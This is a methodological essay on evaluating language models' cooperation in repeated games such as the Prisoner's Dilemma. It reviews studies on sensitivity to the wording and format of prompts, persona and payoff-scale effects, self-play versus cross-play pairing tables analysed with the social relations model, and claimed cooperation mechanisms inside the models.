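A model can learn about its partner without acting on what it has learned. GPT-4 predicted the alternating partner's moves but kept choosing its own preferred option. Llama's activations were a better guide to its partner than its moves were.

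Models can also choose the right move against a partner they have not identified. The 14-billion-parameter model recognised the random partner only 26% of the time, little better than guessing among five options, yet it made the best move with a probability of 87%. It defected when it was unsure, which happens to be the best move against a random partner. Sobotka and colleagues also found that a model could respond well to a partner whose type was hard to read from its activations. They described two possible types of partner by their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play. This made the partner's type hardest to read from the activations, but Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response 94% of the time, more often than when the prompt stated each type's strategy. They suggest that Llama may have chosen directly from the record of moves and its own payoffs, without first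 deciding which type it faced.

A model that forecasts well but doesn't use its forecasts may play differently after a small change to the prompt, as GPT-4 did. If a model plays well but forecasts badly, it succeeds only with new partners for whom its usual move is the right one. For example, defecting when uncertain did the 14-billion-parameter model no harm against the random player, but it prevented the model from cooperating with tit-for-tat.

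## Varying the persona, the wording and the format of the prompt

GPT-4 began to take turns when the prompt asked it to make a prediction first. If such a small change can alter a model's play, an evaluator needs to know which results depend on how the prompt is written. A disposition worth attributing to a model should persist through changes that leave the game and the model's role the same, such as renaming the moves, translating the rules or showing the history in sentences instead of a table, because none of these gives a player a reason to play differently.

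A persona that changes the role tests how far instructions override the model's default behavior. If the prompt includes "You are selfish" and the model stops cooperating, it has followed an instruction, and its earlier cooperation may still be a stable default.

Ye and colleagues described the same payoffs in neutral, moral and risk-related terms. The moral version called the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", which may act as an instruction to cooperate. The risk version called cooperation "safer", which is false because a cooperator can get 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1. A model that plays differently under this version may be responding to the false claim.

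### Crossing the changes

Changing one feature at a time can give the wrong answer, because the effect of a persona can reverse when the payoffs change. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, told Claude Haiku 4.5 that it was either cooperative or selfish. With the standard payoffs, it cooperated 18 percentage points more often as the cooperative character than as the selfish one. When they divided all the payoffs by ten, it cooperated 23 points less often as the cooperative character.

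A factorial design avoids this by combining every version of each feature with every version of the others. One possible design is:

| Feature | Versions | Does it leave the game and role the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | None, cooperative, selfish | No, it changes the role |
| Format of the instructions | Prose, bullets, table | Yes |
| Framing | Neutral, moral | The game, but perhaps not the role |
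| Action labels | Cooperate/Defect, A/B, B/A | Yes |
| Language | English and one other | Yes, if the translation is exact |
| Payoff scale | Divided by 10, standard, multiplied by 100 | Yes |
| History format | Table, sentences | Yes |

These versions make 648 prompts. If a model plays 30 ten-round runs with each prompt against each of four scripts and a copy of itself, it makes about 1.17 million decisions. At the prices Han and colleagues paid, that would cost about $110 to $1,950 per model. A cheaper option, at $2 to $30, is to draw 60 of the prompts at random, use the same 60 for every model, and play five runs with each opponent. When prompts affect play more than chance does, extra prompts are more useful than extra runs of the same prompt.

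The evaluator then checks whether three results hold across prompts that leave the game and role the same:

- the average cooperation rate with each opponent
- the ranking of the models
- the size of each model's reaction to its partner, P(C | C) − P(C | D)

Changing the prompt can alter how often a model cooperates without altering how strongly it reacts to its partner. Suppose a model cooperates after 95% of its partner's cooperative moves and 25% of the partner's defections under one prompt, and after 75% and 5% under another. It cooperates less under the second prompt, but the difference between the two rates is 70 percentage points in both cases. Each version of the prompt also needs its own comprehension check, because a model may misread a table or a translation that a person would find clear.

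### One persona in three formats

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues gave four models a persona with instructions to maximise long-term payoff, study the opponent for patterns to exploit, adjust strategy to gain an advantage and stay competitive. They presented the same persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Two copies of the same model, both given the same format, then played ten rounds against each other, with 30 runs per condition.

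GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph, 97.0% with the table and 23.0% with the bullets. The drop from the paragraph to the bullets was 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). The table below shows the percentage-point change in cooperation for all four models.

| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
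| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The paragraph and the bullets also differ slightly in wording. "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate instruction in the bullets, while the paragraph only mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence. This difference can't explain GPT-5.2's fall, because the table repeats the four bullets word for word and adds only labels such as "Goal" and "Style".

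Which model looks robust depends on which formats the evaluator compares. GPT-5.2 is the steadiest of the four models between prose and table and Gemini the least steady, but their positions reverse between bullets and table. The same team's earlier position paper from May, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reported that switching the persona between prose and bullets had essentially no effect on DeepSeek, a change of about 1 point. In the October results, the table lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 7.7 points.

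Other changes had smaller effects. Moral framing raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, but no framing changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by more than 3.3 points. Presenting the history differently changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no statistically detectable effect on the other models.

Every format assigned the strategic role, so these results don't show how stable the models are without a persona. The software also recorded an answer as a defection if it was still unreadable after a retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would make the model seem less cooperative.

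### Why the effect can grow or vanish between two models

Ye and colleagues also had each model play the minimum set of four scripts described in the second section. They measured how much a change of format altered cooperation in each setting:

*S*(scripts) = the average, over the four scripts, of the absolute change in the cooperation rate

*S*(copies) = the absolute change in the cooperation rate when two copies play each other

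*A* = *S*(copies) − *S*(scripts)

They call a positive *A* amplification and a negative *A* attenuation.

| Formats compared | Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and bullets | Scripts | 0.271 | 0.315 | 0.070 | 0.101 |
| | Copies | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.357 | 0.013 |
| Prose and table | Scripts | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| | Copies | 0.012 | 0.143 | 0.360 | 0.077 |

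Ye and colleagues emphasise the comparison between prose and bullets, where three families showed amplification and only DeepSeek showed attenuation. Between prose and table, however, DeepSeek showed no detectable difference between the two settings, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed strong attenuation, so attenuation is not limited to one family.

Amplification doesn't require learning about the partner. Suppose a player opens with cooperation, then cooperates after 98% of its partner's cooperative moves and 10% of its partner's defections. A new format lowers the 98% to 90%. Over ten rounds, this reduces the player's cooperation by about 7 percentage points on average against the four scripts, but by 21 points against a copy with the same format. The effect is larger against a copy because when either player defects, the other usually defects in the next round.

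That feedback can't fully explain GPT-5.2's behavior. In the May paper, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose when it played the script that always cooperates. That is the largest possible difference against that script, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in every round with the prose and defected in every round with the table, including the first. But in the October experiment, it cooperated 97.0% of the time with a copy of itself when both had the table, so it must have cooperated in the first round of most of those games, before it had seen its partner make a move.

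The description of the partner is a more likely cause. When GPT-5.2 played a script, the prompt described the opponent as following "a fixed external policy" unknown to the model. When it played a copy, the prompt described "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". A player might reasonably exploit a fixed policy but cooperate with a partner that probably reasons the same way. *A* therefore combines the effects of interaction and of describing the partner differently. To separate these effects, the evaluator could use each description with both kinds of partner, although some descriptions would then be false.

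### Multiplying the payoffs and translating the prompt

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, like stating prices in cents instead of dollars, doesn't change which move is better or by what proportion. A player who cares only about the payoffs should therefore play exactly as before, and few other prompt changes allow such an exact prediction.

Han and colleagues tested it on five models with ten payoff scales, ranging from one hundredth to a thousand times the standard payoffs. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma about two suspects under interrogation, each trying to keep their own penalties low. At the standard scale, each suspect got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator 10. Each model played only copies of itself,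 for a total of 10,000 games.

| Model | Cooperation at 0.01 times the standard payoffs | At the standard payoffs | At 1,000 times | Highest minus lowest, all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% | 24.3 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% | 9.5 points |
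| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 63.6 points |

Cooperation changed with the scale in all five models by more than chance would explain. The ranking of the models changed too, mostly because of Grok, which was the least cooperative model at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at the largest. Among the other four, only GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 swapped places between those two scales.

Han and colleagues then took the average cooperation rate for each of the 250 combinations of model, language and scale, and divided the variance among its sources:

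| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Scale affecting models differently | 17.9% |
| Language affecting models differently | 17.0% |
| Scale, the same for all models | 5.8% |
| Scale having different effects in different languages | 3.6% |
| Language, the same for all models | 1.5% |
| Remainder, including chance | 8.7% |

The model matters most, but an evaluator who uses one language and one scale can't observe its average effect separately. The evaluator sees only the sum of the model's share, the two shares for effects that differ between models, and the remainder, which is 89.0%. Only about half of that sum reflects differences between models that persist across the prompts. Scale alone accounts for 5.8%, but without Grok this falls to 0.9% and is no longer statistically detectable.

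The language results need more caution because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward, so they differed from the others in more than language. Comparing scales within one language avoids this problem, but the effect of scale still varied widely. Grok's cooperation rate in English rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at two larger ones, while Qwen3's in French varied by only 8 percentage points.

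Part of the scale effect was already present in the first round, before the models had seen any moves. Grok's cooperation varied across scales by 76 points in the first round and 62 in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied by 18 and then 9. The variation might shrink like this if a model's initial expectations depended on the scale and it revised them as it saw its partner's moves. But the first-round rates come from a ninth as many decisions, so chance inflates their range more. When a model plays a copy of itself, the moves it sees also change with the scale. Playing the models against the same scripts at each scale would be a better test.

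Han and colleagues also report that the models' own last moves predicted their next moves better than their partners' last moves did. For Qwen3, the effect was 0.75 for its own last move and −0.10 for its partner's, where tit-for-tat would score 0 and 1. The 0.75 is misleading because it combines games in which Qwen3 had different personas. Qwen3 cooperated 7.2% of the time when the prompt called it cooperative and 79.8% when the prompt called it selfish. A mix of players who cooperated at those two rates and ignored all earlier moves would still show an effect of about 0.54, because a player who had just cooperated would probably be a "selfish" one, and so likely to cooperate again. Evaluators should therefore measure a model's reaction to its partner separately for each prompt and then average the results.

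### Telling the model who it is

In early experiments, Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters and had it play economic games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model matched its level of cooperation to the character to some extent, but it was poor at adjusting to what its partner did. An instruction can evidently change how often a model cooperates without making it respond sensibly to its partner.

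Later models don't always respond to such instructions as intended. Han and colleagues gave each model a one-sentence persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how much more often each model cooperated as the cooperative character than as the selfish one.

| Model | No payoff above 1 | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 points | +2 points |
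| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 points | −30 points |

Han and colleagues suggest that the story may have confused Qwen3 and Grok. A suspect can cooperate with a fellow suspect or with the police, and a model that interprets "cooperative" as helping the police would have a reason to betray its partner. That would explain why the effect had the wrong sign at every scale in those two models, but not why it changed sign with the payoffs in Claude and Gemini. An evaluator could test this by asking each model whom it is supposed to cooperate with, or by removing the police from the story.

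Longer personas can also have little effect. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote 20 characters with short life stories, such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain and a man who retaliates if betrayed. Four small open models played these characters in European Portuguese. In each of 15 rounds, the two players talked and then chose to split or steal, with the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini with the same prompt.

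Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Phi4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, even though some of the characters were cynical or selfish. The two Gemma models varied more. Across all four models, the trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most, and the characters Leon and colleagues call analytical exploited the partner most.

The first result is better supported than the second. The experiment ran one session for each combination of 20 characters, four models and two temperature settings, for a total of 160. The analytical group had only two characters, so its result comes from 16 sessions.

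The partner also had no fixed rule for choosing its moves. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the high cooperation, and that Ministral often announced its decision while talking. A character could therefore change the partner's behaviour through conversation, and the model would be reacting to a different partner. Scripting the partner's moves and dialogue would prevent this. Another way to impose a persona is to steer the model's activations directly, which doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt but needs its own checks.

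### No disposition, or one that depends on the prompt?

These results could mean that the models have no stable disposition to cooperate. GPT-5.2's cooperation with its copy rose by 74 points when a list became a table with the same phrases, and Grok went from last to first when the penalties had more zeros. If changes with no bearing on the game have effects that large, a statement such as "GPT-5.2 is cooperative" may be true only for the prompt tested.

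On the other reading, the disposition is the model's stable response to prompts. A complete description would include how GPT-5.2 plays with each kind of prompt, just as a description of tit-for-tat includes how it responds to each kind of move. Han and colleagues lean toward this reading when they call cooperation rates joint properties of the model, the language, the persona and the payoff scale. Some evidence suggests that the response to a given prompt is stable. When Han and colleagues repeated the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite experiment at four scales, the cooperation rates differed from the first set by only 0.2 to 3.8 points.

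In their May paper, Ye and colleagues consider the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to details. Survey answers, for example, depend on wording, yet we still say that people have opinions. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed tests for this sensitivity, and that studies with language models need them too. The size of the effect also matters. According to Han and colleagues, changing the stakes in experiments with people usually has a modest effect, which tends to go in the same direction within a given game. Rescaling the payoffs, however, moved the five models by up to 64 points, often in opposite directions.

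The second reading also risks becoming true by definition, because any behaviour can be written as a list with one entry for each prompt. Such a list predicts nothing about prompts that aren't on it. The reading is useful only if it gives a description simple enough to predict the model's play with new prompts, which researchers can test.

Han and colleagues' cooperation rates allow a rough version of that test, which predicts the rate at each payoff scale, except the smallest and the largest, as the average of the rates at the two neighbouring scales. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the predictions are all within about 3 points of the actual rates. For Grok, the prediction is wrong by 18 points at half the standard payoffs and by 22 points at a hundred times the standard. Both errors come from dips that appear in all five languages, so they are unlikely to be chance. Grok's response to the payoff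 scale is therefore fairly stable but hard to predict, and an evaluator who had not tested those two scales would have missed the dips. Claude's average response is simple to describe, but the average does not show the reversal in how it responds to personas.

A factorial experiment could extend this test to the other features. The evaluator would fit a simple statistical model to the cooperation rates on some prompts and use it to predict the rates on the rest. Accurate predictions for new combinations of features and new paraphrases would favour the second reading, especially if the language model's reaction to its partner stayed the same while its average cooperation rate changed. The first reading would gain support if paraphrases with the same meaning kept producing large changes that couldn't be predicted from the earlier prompts. Ye and colleagues measured cooperation and payoffs,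 not the reaction to the partner, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.2 kept the same reaction rule when the format changed.

Until such data exist, an evaluator can at least calculate how many prompts a comparison of models needs. Suppose that models' true average rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that equivalent prompts move any one model with a standard deviation of 30 points. With *k* prompts per model, drawn independently, the share of the variance between measured rates that reflects real differences between models is

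15² / (15² + 30² / *k*)

With one prompt, that share is 20%, so a ranking would mostly reflect the choice of prompt. It takes 16 prompts to reach 80%.

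## Pairing every model with every other model

Scripted opponents and written histories show how a model responds to partners that the evaluator designed. In deployment, its partners will often be other models, and each will respond to the other's moves. To study this, the evaluator can pair every model with every other model and with a copy of itself, as Affonso did with 16 of the 25 models. The results form a table in which each cell gives the row model's cooperation rate with the column model.

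The diagonal cells come from self-play and the rest from cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the self-play score as the mean of the diagonal and the cross-play score as the mean of the remaining cells. They study reinforcement learning agents, not language models, but the definitions apply to both. If a game has two different roles, each model in a pair should play both.

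Self-play is less obvious to define for a language model. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use the term for two instances of one model that have the same prompt and differ only in role. They chose this definition because developers may train a model to work well with copies of itself. They also had models write programs that could play both roles. There, self-play meant running the two halves of one program together. Combining halves from two programs by the same model counted as cross-play and scored clearly lower. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make two players compatible. A copy with a different persona or prompt format should have its own row in the table.

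### Why self-play misleads

A game that Hayler and colleagues adapted from earlier research on coordination shows how a model can do well with itself and badly with others. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal to Bob at no loss of points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. She and Bob have never agreed on what the light means, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5 points.

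Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, which let two copies of it coordinate. In one game, however, its partner GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. The cross-play scores were well below the 5 points that any pair could have guaranteed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, self-play also doesn't show how a model reacts to being exploited. At temperature zero, two copies with identical prompts make the same move in every round, so neither ever cooperates while the other defects. Even with some randomness, a model that opens with cooperation and returns it plays against a copy that does the same. The four cooperative strategies in the first section all score 100% in self-play.

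Self-play results sometimes set the range for cross-play results. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. When they mixed models, the score reliably fell between the self-play scores of the weaker and the stronger model. That range is useful if the two scores are close together. If one model always cooperates with its copy and another never does, the range is so wide that it predicts almost nothing about how they will play together.

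Some evaluators leave out self-play. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of 22 social games, has every model play every role against the other models, then gives each model a single rating. A single rating makes models easy to rank, but it assumes that a model is equally strong against every opponent.

### Splitting a cell into four parts

Psychologists who study groups of people have the same kind of table, and in 1984 David Kenny and Larry La Voie published a way of analysing it called the social relations model. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, explain it with people in a bar. Alan may smile a lot at Debby because he smiles a lot at everyone, because everyone smiles a lot at her, or because of something particular between the two.

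For language models, the same idea gives

cooperation of *i* with *j* = *m* + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *g*(*i*, *j*) + noise

Here *m* is the mean of the whole table. The actor effect *a*(*i*) is how much more model *i* cooperates than average across all its partners. The partner effect *b*(*j*) is how much more cooperation model *j* receives than average. The pair effect *g*(*i*, *j*), which psychologists call the relationship effect, is what remains of *i*'s cooperation with *j* after subtracting the other three terms.

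Take an invented table for three models:

| | With A | With B | With C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Column mean | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The overall mean is 0.50. Subtracting it from the row means gives actor effects of +0.20 for A, +0.10 for B and −0.30 for C. Subtracting it from the column means gives partner effects of +0.13, +0.07 and −0.20. From these we would expect A to cooperate with C at a rate of 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.50. The actual rate is 0.40, so the pair effect is −0.10. The pair effects for all nine cells are:

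| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| B | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.13 | −0.07 | +0.20 |

To find how much each part contributes, we square the nine cells' distances from 0.50 and add the squares, which gives 0.70. Actor effects account for 0.42 of this (60%), partner effects for 0.187 (27%), and pair effects for 0.093 (13%).

The self-play score in this table is 0.60 and the cross-play score is 0.45. Self-play overstates how A treats other models by 0.30 and how B treats them by 0.15, but it matches how C treats them.

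C cooperates at 0.20 with every partner, but the largest pair effect is for C playing its own copy, which an evaluator might take as a sign that C favours its own kind. B's rate is 0.10 below A's in every column, so A and B respond to their partners in the same way. If we drop C's row, all the pair effects vanish. They arise because A and B adapt to their partners while C, the model with the large pair effects, does not. It is safer to check how each row changes from column to column before interpreting a pair effect.

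The row means above work only if the table includes self-play. Without the diagonal, A never plays itself, and because A is the partner that attracts the most cooperation, its row mean understates how cooperative it is. *ARRMA*, a paper on how people perceive one another's behaviour, gives the correction. For three models, the actor effect is 4/3 of the row mean plus 2/3 of the column mean minus twice the overall mean, all calculated without the diagonal. For A, this gives 0.80 + 0.33 − 0.90 = 0.23, compared with 0.15 from simple subtraction. Estimating the whole statistical model from such a table requires at least four members, according to Kenny (1998) in *Social Relations Modeling Information*.

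### Partner effects without learning

A partner effect shows that cooperation depends on who the partner is, but not that anyone learned about the partner. Suppose three players follow the same fixed rule, tit-for-tat, and each plays ten rounds against each of three scripts, which cooperate at random 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Each player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, so its expected cooperation rates are 0.91, 0.55 and 0.19. The three players' rows in the table of expected rates are identical, so all the variation comes from partner effects.

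In the invented table, the models that cooperate most also receive the most cooperation. Kenny calls this generalized reciprocity. We would expect it if most models in the pool return the level of cooperation they receive, whether by a reaction rule or by learning. It also means that a model's partner effect depends partly on its own behavior, since A receives more cooperation than C because it gives more.

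Splitting the rates by round shows when partner and pair effects appear. The first round should have none unless the prompt identifies the partner. Against a steady partner, tit-for-tat has responded in full by round 2, while a learner's response grows as it gets more evidence. But partner effects that grow over a game between two models don't prove learning, because a single defection can set off a longer and longer run of retaliation. Distinguishing learning from retaliation requires the scripts and written histories described in earlier sections.

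### Separating pair effects from noise

With only one run per pair, an evaluator can't tell a real pair effect from chance, because both are whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Back and Kenny therefore require at least two observations of each pair, and tests of language models usually need many more.

Suppose that cooperation rates in repeated runs of the same pairing have a standard deviation of 0.30, which is plausible when one early defection can decide the rest of a game. In a table of *N* models with *n* runs per cell, noise adds on average

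(*N* − 1)² × 0.30² / *n*

to the pair effects' sum of squares, if the errors in different cells are independent. For three models and one run, that is 0.36, nearly four times the true value of 0.093. With 30 runs it falls to 0.012. The evaluator can estimate the standard deviation from the spread of runs within cells and subtract the noise.

The errors are not quite independent, because one run of A against B supplies both A's rate with B and B's rate with A. If chance sets off mutual retaliation, both rates fall. To get accurate error margins, the evaluator should resample whole runs, keeping the two players' rates together.

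Wolski and colleagues warn that when every agent plays every other, a few weak agents take part in a large share of the pairings and can lower the average. Conclusions about models in general must therefore treat the number of models as the sample size, however many pairings or runs there are.

### One defector among cooperators

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) give one of the more complete pairing tables for language models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, posted in April 2026 and since revised. They tested four older open models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion. Each model was paired with every other model in both seating orders, for a total of 12 pairings. Every pairing played four games of 50 rounds, in ten separate runs. The models answered directly, after step-by-step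 reasoning, or after private reasoning.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played the Battle of the Sexes, a stag hunt and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each should choose at random.

For each game, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far the move frequencies were from the nearest Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a distance of 0 means that both players always defected, and a distance of 2 means that both always cooperated. The table gives the range of average distances when the models answered directly.

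| Players | Prisoner's Dilemma | Battle of the Sexes | Stag hunt | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with its copy | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Each larger model with its copy | 2.00 | 0.00–0.30 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Two different larger models (6 pairings) | 2.00 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B with a larger model (6 pairings) | 0.07–0.09 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.29–0.38 |

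In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with one another. When any of them played against Llama 3 8B, which almost always defected, the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average, as the distance of 0.09 implies.

Three models looked like unconditional cooperators in self-play, but their first encounter with a defector showed that they were not. The pairings do not show what strategy they follow instead. A tit-for-tat player whose partner cooperates once in 50 rounds cooperates at most twice itself, which gives a distance of 0.06, close to the 0.07 in most of the mixed pairings. If we round the cooperation rates to 0 and 1, actor effects and partner effects each account for 43% of the variation and pair effects for 14%. A pool of three tit-for-tat players and one that always defects would produce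 the same split.

The larger models stopped cooperating with the 8B model but kept cooperating with each other, so the collapse did not spread beyond pairs that included the 8B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos nonetheless describe it as contagious and say that a single defecting agent brings down cooperation in mixed populations. Their games did not test this, because each had only two players and began afresh. All six mixed pairings also included the 8B, so they provide evidence about only one defector.

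The result also depends on the models answering without reasoning first. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 70B almost always defected, even against its own copy, and Qwen 2.5 32B varied widely between runs. In cross-play, reasoning weakened both the collapse in the mixed pairs and the full cooperation between larger models, but did not fully remove either. Most models in use today reason before they act, so results from direct answers may be weak evidence of how they behave.

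In the other games, the results varied with whether a model was player A or player B. In the Battle of the Sexes, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the option that player A prefers, whichever model was player A. That option was also listed first, so the cause could be the seat or the order of the options. In matching pennies, pairs of larger models came close to the right frequencies by alternating in step, but player A still finished up to 64 points ahead because regular switching is easy to beat. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage moved to player B in 11 of 12 pairings.

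Cross-play scores average the two seatings, which hides any difference between them. An evaluator should compare the seatings first and average them only if they agree.

### The mechanism proposed for the cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that passes the activations after each layer through the model's final output step. This gives a probability of cooperation after each layer.

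| Model | Early and middle layers | Late peak | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Favour defection up to layer 23 of 31 | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 97% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Fall as low as 13% | 97% | 59% |

The researchers call the late swing a "cooperative override" and propose that all three models compute it but differ in how far the end of the network then corrects it. The untuned 8B also has the override, with a peak near 99% and no correction afterwards, so it seems to come from the original training on text and not from later training to be helpful.

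There is good evidence that one direction in the 8B model's activations controls its decision to cooperate. When the activations' component along that direction was set to 20 different values at a single position in layer 22, the probability of cooperation rose steadily with the value, from 0% to 93%, while the model's text stayed fluent. However, repeating the procedure on three fresh sets of prompts produced a different direction from the original each time, and setting the component along the new direction had little effect. "Circuit" also overstates the finding, because disabling the five attention heads that attended most to the partner's past moves changed the probability of cooperation by only 4 percentage points.

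The link from the final correction to behaviour is the weakest part. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the final outputs rank the three models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning, and they describe Llama 3 70B as fully cooperative in that condition. But in their results its distance there is 0.00, which means constant defection. Llama 3 70B therefore had the highest final probability of cooperation but was the least cooperative of the three. The final outputs fit the direct answers better, since the 8B defected and the other two cooperated when answering directly, but the comparison covers only three models.

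The override does not explain the pairing table either. It could explain why the larger models cooperate by default, but not why they stopped within a few rounds of meeting the 8B. The researchers tested causes only in the 8B, the model that defected anyway. At every layer, a probe trained on its activations classified the partner as cooperating or defecting without error. But the partner in those histories had made the same move every time, so detecting a repeated word was enough.

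Changing the wording of the prompt mattered more than anything else. The table shows how often player A cooperated in self-play when answering directly.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and its equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Names the game only | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Doesn't name the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
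| Doesn't name it, payoffs doubled plus one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Also calls the moves Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' full cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The 8B model's late swing also disappeared with neutral labels.

The 8B model defected when the prompt called the game the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated about half the time when the prompt left out the name, and always cooperated when the payoffs were changed as well. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran the 12 pairings only with the name in the prompt. Without it, the pool might have contained no defector. An actor effect, like any other rate in the table, therefore describes a model with a particular prompt.

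### When the prompt says who the partner is

Self-play results are also harder to interpret if the models are told that they are playing a copy. Extra cooperation could then come from how the two copies play or from the information about the partner in the prompt, as with GPT-5.2 in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues measured how models respond to an announcement about their partner when they have no history of play to learn from. They gave nine models a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the partner was. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

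Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) went from full defection at a similarity score of 0% to full cooperation at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and returned to full defection at 100%. GPT-4o mixed its moves throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose. Each rate comes from ten answers, so differences of 10 or 20 points between neighbouring scores could be chance.

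In their written reasoning, the models treated cooperation as a way to earn more. If two players are likely to choose alike, each can take its own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate too. With the first section's payoffs, a player who expects its partner to make the same move with probability *s* and to defect otherwise gets 3*s* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when *s* is above one third. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the player's choice does not cause the partner's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker and defected.

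The source of the score had little effect on how the models played. When Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded it. DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time when the score reached 100%, and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some cases when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

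The team then calculated real scores for each pair of five models from how often the two models' answers agreed on a set of test questions, and had the pairs play. With scores from questions about moral choices or personality, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers differed widely, they defected almost every time. Only the numbers in the prompt differed between the two cases. In a pairing table, such numbers would produce pair effects before either model had made a move.

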